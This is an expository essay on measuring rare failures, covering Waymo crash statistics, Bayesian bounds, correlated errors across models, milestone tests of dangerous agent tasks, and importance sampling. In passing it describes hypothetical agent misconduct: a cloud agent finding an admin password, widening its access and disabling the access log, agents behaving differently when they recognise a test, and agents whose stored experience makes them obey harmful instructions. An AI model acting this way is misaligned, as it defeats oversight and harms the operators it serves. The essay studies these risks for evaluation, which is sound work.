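Aircraft software has to meet far stricter targets than one violation in 1,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy of such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

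Engineers had hoped to get around this with reliability growth models, which use the failures found so far to predict how reliable a program will be after the next repair. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

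They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and take little time to test on each one. If a system handled one input a month in service and a test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. This only partly helps with an agent built on a language model, because the simulator can skip the idle hours between tasks but not the time the model needs to work on each one.

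Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They showed that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, its chance of surviving another period of the same length is only about one half. For the cloud agent, someone who began by treating every value of p as equally likely should put the probability of a violation in the next 3,000 tasks at about 50%. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing with other evidence, such as good engineering practice and the structure of the system, helps, but not enough to validate the most extreme requirements for complex software.

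Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

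Estimating the death rate takes far longer than bounding it, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many deaths occur. An error of 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to put a comparable bound on the injury rate.

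In a simulator, 10,000 virtual cars driving at 25 miles per hour would cover 275 million miles in 46 days. This solves the problem of driving enough miles only if a simulated mile is as good evidence of safety as a real one.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for. By the end of June 2026, it had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

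Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures also imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the finding. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report even bumps that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

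The two injury percentages are almost identical, but they rest on different counts. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's estimate of 3.77, partly because Waymo adds an estimate for injury crashes that people never report. Their count for Waymo's own cars is lower by a similar factor because they excluded minor incidents. The percentage therefore seems to depend little on the method, while the absolute rates depend heavily on definitions. The study also relies on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

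Part of the difference may be because nearly half of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The totals also include crashes that other drivers caused. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of the 64. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 more recent crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and also found many serious mistakes by other drivers.

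The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in their data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a one in three chance of having no fatal crash over that distance.

At least one fatal crash has occurred since. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists a collision in San Francisco in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old died. Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but any would be among the three it reports with a serious injury or worse.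 At most three were therefore fatal, unless some are missing from the count because Waymo could not obtain the police report.

With one fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound is 1.75 per 100 million miles, and with three it is 2.86. Even with no fatal crashes it would have been 1.10, slightly above Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09. But that benchmark is a national average that includes motorways, which differ from city streets. Against the 2.2 from Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's record would be significantly better than that of human drivers with one fatal crash, but not with two. So the answer depends on one crash and on the choice of benchmark. Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

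The 271 million miles combine many software releases. Waymo had driven about 171 million miles by December 2025, according to its figures at the time, so more than a third of the total comes from the first half of 2026. Waymo defends combining releases as normal in road safety research, since splitting the data would leave too little in each part. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the fleet has done so far, but a passenger rides with the current release. If one release drove 30 million miles without a death before being replaced, its own record would only show a rate below 10 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about nine times the national human rate.

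Applying the pooled record to the newest release assumes that updates do not make the car more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant if a separate safety system can stop the car whenever the main software errs, and updates do not change that system. They also fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data on disengagements, the moments when a human test driver takes over. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests but warned against treating fewer disengagements as evidence of greater safety, partly because drivers who trust the car may intervene too late.

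### Using what is known before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation does not use what engineers knew about the car before testing it. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes about the failure rate before the test, and then updates the prior with the results. This gives the probability that the failure rate is below the bound, which is what most people mistakenly think "95% confidence" means.

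Choosing the prior is difficult. Few engineers can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and with no failures in the data, an arbitrary choice can determine the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only a strict goal for the failure rate, ε, and the probability θ that the system meets it. Many priors fit these two numbers, and the method uses the one least favourable to the system.

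After n miles without a failure, the least favourable case is easy to describe. Cars that meet the goal only just meet it, and cars that miss it are only just worse than the bound b that the developer wants to claim, which makes them as hard as possible to expose. The probability that the failure rate is below b is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues set b to the human death rate and ε to a rate a hundred times lower. An engineer who is 90% sure before testing that the car meets the strict goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to reach 95% confidence. An engineer who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

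For the cloud agent, take b as one violation in 1,000 tasks and ε as one in 100,000:

| Belief before the test that the agent meets the strict goal | Probability after 3,000 clean runs that p is below 0.1% | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at least 68% | 5,191 |
| 50% | at least 95% | 2,973 |
| 90% | at least 99.4% | 755 |

The standard reading of 3,000 runs without a failure thus matches the belief of someone who, before the tests, thought the agent equally likely to be better or worse than the bound. A sceptic who gave it a 10% chance of being better should still see, after the tests, nearly one chance in three that it is worse.

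A single violation can cancel the benefit of a strong prior. The least favourable case then assumes that agents meeting the goal almost never break a rule, so the violation is strong evidence that this agent doesn't meet it. If the lowest conceivable violation rate is one in a quadrillion, the figure Zhao and colleagues use for cars, one violation raises the number of runs needed from 755 to about 28,000.

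So the conclusion depends on whether the engineer can justify θ. Experience with similar products can help, but it is weak evidence for a new kind of agent. Zhao and colleagues put more weight on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. For the cloud agent, that subsystem would be the runtime monitor that guards delete commands. A proof that the monitor works could justify strong confidence about the backup rule, but not about the other two rules.

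Zhao and colleagues also name simulation as a source of prior confidence. Waymo's researchers used it to reconstruct fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, with the Waymo software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but self-driving software may also cause crashes that no human would, and reconstructions of human drivers' crashes cannot include those.

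Supporting a strict goal also takes a great deal of simulation. Even by the zero-failure formula, 90% confidence in a death rate a hundred times below the human one requires 21 billion simulated miles without a death. The same runs also can't be counted twice. If the cloud agent's developer concludes from the 3,000 simulated tasks that the agent probably meets its strict goal, the developer needs other evidence to update that belief, such as a supervised trial on real servers.

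No amount of simulation can raise θ above the developer's trust in the simulator. If the simulator has a one-in-five chance of omitting a hazard that would make the car miss its goal, θ cannot exceed 80%. At 80%, the car needs 144 million real miles without a death, more than twice the 69 million.

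## What do single runs say about long tasks and many attempts?

The violation probability p describes one task, but a company that deploys an agent will give it thousands. The zero-failure bound after 3,000 clean runs still allows a p of 0.1%, and an agent with that p commits 10 violations in 10,000 tasks on average. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one violation in N tasks is

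1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Over 10,000 tasks, the chance is 99.995%. It passes 50% at task 693, which a company running 3,000 tasks a month reaches in about a week.

To keep the chance of any violation in 10,000 tasks below 1%, the chance of a violation on each task, p, must be at most about one in a million. Showing that takes 3 million runs without a violation. Few companies will do that many, so most should plan for some violations and make sure they can recover from them.

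Heavier use also produces rarer situations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probabilities that individual queries produce an unwanted behaviour to forecast how the risk grows with the number of queries. A million users will probably send some of the worst queries, which a test of a few thousand may not include. The forecasts don't account for changes in the kind of query.

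The average of 10 violations holds whether or not the tasks are independent, because averages add up either way. The 99.995% figure holds only if the tasks are independent, and the 0.1% bound holds only if the test runs were independent.

### Repeated scenarios

In the running example, each of the 3,000 runs had its own scenario. Suppose the developer had instead written 100 scenarios and run each one 30 times. The total would be the same, but the runs would contain much less information, because if a scenario has no trap in it, 30 clean runs mostly confirm what the first few showed.

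Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between scenarios rather than between runs of the same scenario. When ρ is 0, repeating a scenario is as informative as writing a new one, and when ρ is 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run.

The effect on precision follows from adding up the m runs of one scenario. If each run has variance σ², the variance of the sum contains m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². It is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent runs. Dividing the number of runs by this factor, called the design effect, gives the effective sample size:

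n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 30 runs per scenario and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 194 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that putting 194 into the zero-failure formula is only a rule of thumb, because the design effect corrects a variance. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the violation probability follows a smooth distribution across scenarios. For the cloud agent, this model gives a bound about half as high as the rule of thumb does. The rule of thumb is more accurate if violations are concentrated in a few scenarios, for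 example because those scenarios contain a fault that shows up in half of their runs.

The cautious alternative is to use the number of scenarios, 100, as the sample size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when results within a cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster acts as a single observation. A bound based on 100 observations is valid for any ρ, as long as the scenarios are independent draws from the operational profile.

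| How the developer counts the 3,000 clean runs | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound on p at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All runs independent | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.5 | 400 | 0.75% |
| Design effect, ρ = 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| One observation per scenario | 100 | 3.0% |

Choosing between these is awkward because the developer can't estimate ρ from a test without violations, where every run has the same score. The value has to come from elsewhere. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. A value of 0.5 is therefore realistic for correct answers, but the correlation for violations may differ. Without evidence about violations, counting scenarios is safer.

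For a fixed number of runs, testing more scenarios is better than repeating the same ones, because repeats don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which scenarios the developer happened to pick. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, in which running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. Repeats are still useful for measuring how often the agent fails in a particular scenario.

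Scenarios that look new can repeat each other if they come from the same template. Kaur calculates that 25 test prompts per template, with a correlation of only 0.1, give a design effect of 3.4. With that design effect, 3,000 distinct scenarios would provide about as much information as 880 independent ones.

Test reports often leave out the information readers need to make this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on the early language model Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts were flagged for harmful responses. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give how many were harmful. Without that number, a reader can estimate how many prompts are risky but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

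### Shared causes

Violations in deployment can also be related. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks a day. One agent breaks a rule at random in one task out of 1,000. Another follows every rule except on one day in 1,000, when the storage service reports dates in an unusual format and the agent breaks a rule in every task. Both have a p of 0.1% and average 10 violations in 100 days. Over that period, the company will almost certainly see a few scattered violations from the first agent. With the second, it has about a 90% chance of seeing none and a 10% chance of seeing at least one day with 100 violations.

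The second agent is also much harder to catch. If all 3,000 test runs use the same snapshot of the company's systems, they all take place on the same "day", and the agent passes 99.9% of the time. Using one snapshot makes the runs comparable, but none of them can reveal a fault that appears only on other days. A developer who repeats the test on snapshots from many days has a better chance of finding such a fault.

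Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same faults, so a situation that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail too. Waymo's robotaxis had such a fault in spring 2026, when they drove into construction zones on motorways. The Washington Times (2026) lists one incident in the Phoenix area on 11 April and five on 19 April, then seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Twelve of the 13 incidents fell on two days. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter from the American road safety regulator, puts the number of affected vehicles at 3,871.

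Copies that depend on the same service can also fail together. At least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on Wuhan's roads one evening in March 2026, and police attributed the outage to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A simulator that tests one car at a time would not show how a hundred stalled cars affect a city.

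Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This also affects testing, because a model that judges another model's answers tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself.

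*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much protection comes from diversity. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. This time AI coding agents wrote it, using various models and three programming languages. The researchers ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that passed a screening test. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

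They then combined the versions in groups of three and let the majority decide. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been below one. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of a working agent and a checking agent could therefore underestimate the risk that both fail several hundredfold. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how often models fail together, since a different company name or architecture is weak evidence of independence.

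### Harm that takes several steps

So far, one bad run has been enough to cause a violation. But some harmful outcomes require an agent to succeed at several steps, possibly over many attempts. For example, the cloud agent might have to find a stored administrator password, log in with it, widen its own access rights and switch off the access log.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what tests of separate steps show about the whole task. The harmful event is the agent's success at a dangerous task, so the tester hopes to see the agent fail. The tester divides the task into k milestones, places the agent in a prepared state just before each one, and lets it try several times. If the agent fails every time, the result is a "clean sheet". The tester then wants to know how likely the agent is to complete the whole chain in deployment with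 a budget of B attempts, each of which is one try at one milestone.

The answer depends on what a failed attempt erases. Under full reset, each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it can finish only with k successes in a row. That winning streak can end at attempt k, at attempt k + 1, or at any later attempt up to B, which makes B − k + 1 possibilities. Each has a probability of at most p₁p₂…pₖ, the product of the success rates at the milestones. Adding them up gives

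P(completion) ≤ (B − k + 1) · p₁p₂…pₖ.

If the agent keeps its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are C(B, k) ways to choose them, so

P(completion) ≤ C(B, k) · p₁p₂…pₖ.

An agent with a 1% chance of passing each of a task's four milestones has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finishing within 100 attempts if it starts over after every failure. If it keeps its progress, its chance rises to 1.8%, because it needs only four successes in those 100 attempts.

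In practice, the tester doesn't know the success rates and has only a record of failed attempts. In the central example in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The question is how many attempts the agent can have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The numbers come from a 2024 evaluation by Mary Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at every milestone of one task.

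Ten failures at a single milestone are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. But if all four rates were that high, 40 failures in a row would be far too unlikely. Among the combinations that give 40 failures at least a 2.5% chance, the product of the four rates is largest when they are equal. Each rate is then 8.8%, from (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, and the product is about 0.00006. Under full reset, the bound stays below 1% as long as B − 3 is at most 166, so the budget is 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the budget is only ten attempts.

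A more exact calculation by computer raises the 169 to 185, a small change compared with the gap between 169 and 10. A single checkpoint also makes a large difference. If the agent keeps its progress after passing the second milestone, the same method gives a budget of 20.

More testing widens the gap:

| Failed attempts at each of four milestones | Budget if each failure resets the task | Budget if the agent keeps its progress |
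|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests multiplies the budget of attempts by about 15 under full reset, but only about doubles it if the agent keeps its progress between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need about 1,200 failed attempts under full reset to support a budget of a million attempts with a risk of at most one in 10,000, and 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

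The company partly controls which of these cases applies. If it restores the servers and changes the passwords after every task, the cloud agent has to start over each time. But if the clean-up misses a file where the agent wrote down the administrator password, that file is a checkpoint. To rely on the larger budget, a developer therefore has to test the clean-up as well as the agent.

### The transport assumption

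All these budgets depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. The success rate at each prepared milestone must be at least as high as the agent's chance of passing that milestone in deployment, no matter what has happened before, including what the agent has already tried, found or stored. The tests do not check this assumption.

Success rates that are right on average can still give a wrong estimate for the whole task, as their counterexample with a hidden shared cause shows. Suppose one in 100 of the company's servers has a flaw that lets every forbidden step succeed, while the other 99 block every one. A tester who picks a fresh server for each attempt measures a 1% success rate at each of two milestones. If the attempts were independent, an agent that tried each milestone once would have a 0.01% chance of passing both. But a real agent stays on the same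 server, so if it passes the first milestone, it will also pass the second. Its true chance of completing the task is 1%, a hundred times higher.

The result for the four-milestone example would weaken even more. If successes can depend on each other in any way, the chance of passing all four in a row could be as high as the chance of passing the hardest one. The 40 failures limit that chance only to 8.8%, compared with 0.006% for the product, so nearly all the strength of the result comes from assuming independence.

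The assumption can fail in other ways. The prepared states may differ from those an agent reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which estimates from milestones were sometimes too low, for this reason or others. The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, or find a route that skips a milestone, which their model of the task does not allow.

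### Memory and learning during use

An agent that learns from its work is a particular problem for the transport assumption, because its chance of success or a violation can change with every task. Many agents store notes on past tasks and retrieve the relevant ones for each new task, so their behaviour can change while the model's weights stay the same.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful instructions. All seven carried out more of these instructions than before, in both web browsing and simulated households. On one browsing test, the share carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check whether longer prompts caused the rise, they replaced the stored experience with extra instructions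 of the same length, and the shares were 38% and 17%. They concluded that notes on how to complete tasks encourage an agent to act when it should refuse. Storing examples of refusals reduced the problem but made the agents turn down harmless requests.

These experiments measured how often agents obey harmful instructions, which is different from breaking a rule during ordinary maintenance. The same mechanism could plausibly affect both. For example, a cloud agent with a thousand notes about successful clean-ups may become quicker to delete things.

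The change can be sudden. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety stayed stable as its memory grew and then collapsed at round 60. Extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would have missed the collapse. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) list deriving bounds from dependent records of an agent's behaviour as an open problem, along with changes after deployment and teams of agents.

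For a limited period, a simple solution is to test whole sequences of tasks. The cloud agent's developer could divide the 3,000 tasks into 60 sequences of 50 and have the agent start each one with an empty memory and build it up as it works. If all 60 sequences are clean, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the chance that a sequence of 50 tasks contains a violation. Fifty independent tasks, each with a violation probability p of 0.1%, would give the same 4.9%. Testing sequences therefore gives an equally tight bound without requiring the tasks within a sequence to be independent.

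The claim covers only the first 50 tasks, however, so an agent that becomes unsafe at task 60 would pass. To cover a month of 3,000 tasks, each test sequence would have to be 3,000 tasks long, and 60 sequences would take 180,000 runs. Clearing the agent's memory after every 50 tasks in deployment would avoid these longer tests, because the agent would never work with more experience than it had in the original ones.

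## Can rare failures be measured with fewer runs?

When violations are rare, nearly every scenario that a tester draws from the operational profile runs without one. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, call an event rare when its probability is around one in 1,000 or less, a range that includes the cloud agent's 0.1% bound. Engineers can make failures more common in the simulator and then correct for the change. Some of these methods only find failures, while others measure how often they occur.

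### Searching for failures

Engineers call a search for failures falsification, because a single violation disproves the claim that an agent never breaks its rules. Suppose a search program tests the cloud agent in 10,000 scenarios chosen to provoke violations and finds 500. The developer can study those violations but can't use them to calculate how often the agent would break its rules in real use, because the program didn't choose scenarios in proportion to how often they occur. All 500 might depend on a condition that occurs once a century or once a week.

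A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues point out that a search can miss a behaviour by trying the wrong kind of input, or by getting stuck before it reaches the worst input. The developer can't calculate a bound on the failure rate from such a search without knowing how much of the failure region it covered. If the developer uses 1,500 of the cloud agent's 3,000 runs for a search and draws the other 1,500 from the profile, the zero-failure formula applies only to the second group, and the bound is 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

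Adaptive stress testing is a search for the likeliest way to fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018), a program controls the random events in the simulator, such as sensor errors or another pilot's manoeuvres. The program learns by trial and error, with a reward for causing a failure and a higher reward for doing so through likely events. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the goal as

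maximise P(s₀, e₁, s₁, …, eₜ, sₜ), subject to sₜ being a failure,

where each s is a state and each e is an event that the program chooses. The program needs no access to the inside of the system under test. Lee used it to find near mid-air collisions with a prototype system for keeping aircraft apart. An extension of the method compares two systems and looks for failures that occur in only one of them, which would suit a developer who wants to know whether an update made an agent worse.

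The most likely failure may not be the most useful one to find. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to produce crashes that no car could have avoided, and to find the same kinds of crash repeatedly. They found a wider range of useful failures by adding knowledge about driving to the search.

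The probability of the most likely failure is also much lower than p, which is the total probability of all the ways to fail. If the most likely sequence of events leading to failure has a probability of one in a billion, and 10,000 other such sequences are about as likely, p is about one in 100,000.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does give a rate. The tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which violations are more common, and then gives each result a weight that undoes the distortion. If P(x) is the probability of scenario x in real use and Q(x) is its probability under the proposal, the estimate from n runs is

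p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · Iᵢ, with w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

Iᵢ is 1 if run i contains a violation and 0 otherwise. If the tester draws a scenario ten times as often as it occurs in real use, a violation in that scenario counts as a tenth of a violation.

At company A in the earlier example, p is 0.00029, and restarting servers makes up 90% of the work but never causes a violation. To estimate p with a relative standard error of 10%, meaning a typical error of a tenth of the true value, plain sampling needs about 345,000 runs. A tester who skips the restarts and uses two-thirds of the runs for changing settings (9% of the work) and one-third for moving data (1%) needs about 21,500 runs for the same precision. The tester then weights each violation by 0.135 if it came from changing settings and by 0.03 if it came from moving data.

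The savings can be much larger when failures are rarer. Plain sampling needs about 100/p runs for a 10% relative standard error, or 100 million when p is one in a million. For importance sampling, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a formula that can be written as

(relative standard error)² = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of runs under the proposal that contain a violation. D measures how unevenly the proposal covers the different ways to fail, and is zero when all violations have the same weight. With r = 10% and D = 0, the right-hand side is 9/n, so a 10% error requires 900 runs. About 90 of them contain a violation, each with a weight of 0.00001, and averaging over all 900 runs gives an estimate of one in a million.

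*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that the best possible proposal produces only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure probability p, so in theory a single run could be enough to measure it. But the tester would already have to know p to build this proposal.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

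Suppose half of the cloud agent's violations happen when a backup is slow, and half when two maintenance tasks overlap. The tester knows only about slow backups and builds a proposal that never produces overlapping tasks. The 900 runs still contain about 90 violations with equal weights, but the estimate is now one in two million, half the true value. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.6 in a million, which excludes the true value. The tester cannot detect this error from the data. Yang and colleagues warn that testers cannot tell from the observed weights whether a proposal covers failures it has not yet produced.

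Giving overlapping tasks a tiny chance of appearing makes the estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average, but a single test will still nearly always give an estimate that is too low. Suppose the proposal produces a violation from overlapping tasks once in 100,000 runs. About 99% of 900-run tests will contain no such violations and give an estimate of half the true value. In the other 1%, one violation with a weight of 0.05 will raise the estimate to about 56 times the true value.

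An estimate of how often an AI fails can be wrong if the definition of failure changes after the samples are collected. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used a small language model that writes children's stories and occasionally writes a toxic one. Two existing methods, each with a proposal built for highly toxic stories, estimated the probability of such stories to within 8%. When they lowered the threshold for "toxic" and reused the same stories, both estimates were about 60% too low, because the proposals had concentrated on stories that met the old definition.

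Aiming a proposal at one kind of failure limits how far a developer can reuse the test results. For example, if an oracle missed files that the agent destroyed by overwriting them, the developer can fix the oracle and apply it to stored traces from plain sampling. But traces from a proposal aimed at delete commands may contain too few cases of overwriting to give a reliable estimate.

### Dangerous drivers on demand

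A driving scenario includes the actions of every nearby driver at every moment, which are too many for a tester to reweight by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a 2023 study in *Nature*, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding simulated drivers to choose when to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, worked poorly because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then used importance weights to correct for the extra danger.

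They tested a real automated car in virtual traffic on closed tracks, and reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same speed-up applied to estimating the death rate, the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would fall to between 88,000 and 8.8 million miles.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds on this work, using dense reinforcement learning to create test environments that adapt. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) also builds on it, citing the *Nature* study as evidence that a learning program can expose failures. It guides learning with a continuous measure of risk, so the program gets useful feedback even without a crash.

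### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Another approach is to divide a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. If a run must reach stage 1 before stage 2, and so on until the violation at stage k, then

p = P(stage 1) · P(stage 2 | stage 1) · … · P(stage k | stage k − 1).

The vertical bar in the formula means "given that the run has reached". If a run has a 10% chance of reaching each of six stages from the one before, p is one in a million. Engineers call this method splitting, and one common form of it is subset simulation.

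For the cloud agent, the tester needs a score for how close a run is to a violation. One stage might be opening the storage tool, and a later one preparing a delete command without having checked the backup. The tester starts several thousand runs, saves the state of those that reach the first stage, and restarts copies from there. Because the agent and its environment behave partly at random, the copies take different paths, and some reach the second stage. Under ideal conditions, with independent runs at every stage, six stages of 5,400 runs each (32,400 in total) give a relative standard error of 10%, which would otherwise take 100 million runs.

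Splitting starts each stage from states that the agent has actually reached. In the previous section's milestone tests, which also broke a task into steps, the tester prepared each starting state by hand and had to assume that it was representative. But splitting requires the tester to save and restore everything that affects the next step, including the agent's conversation and the contents of the servers. Containers make this practical for many software agents.

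*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that splitting can give a very inaccurate estimate if each stage has too few samples. Accuracy also depends on the score used to decide which runs to copy. Liu and colleagues applied a form of splitting to a language model as it wrote. They paused at intervals, sorted the unfinished texts into groups, and copied texts from the groups that seemed more likely to turn toxic. For one prompt, the true probability of a toxic story was about one in 80,000, but 91% of attempts gave an estimate of zero when the texts were sorted at random. Sorting by the model's internal activity worked better, but even the best version still needed half as many samples as plain sampling.

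Splitting works poorly for an agent that gives no warning before a violation. If the cloud agent usually works normally until it deletes the wrong data, there are no intermediate stages from which to restart it.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can fail because it receives an unusual input or because it randomly picks an unusual output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the first kind of failure with three very small models that always chose the most probable next token. They fed the models random text from eight sources, such as lists of Spanish words, and tried to estimate how often the models would output a particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs per case to get reference values, but allowed each estimation method only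 about 65,000.

One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated to values too rare to observe. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

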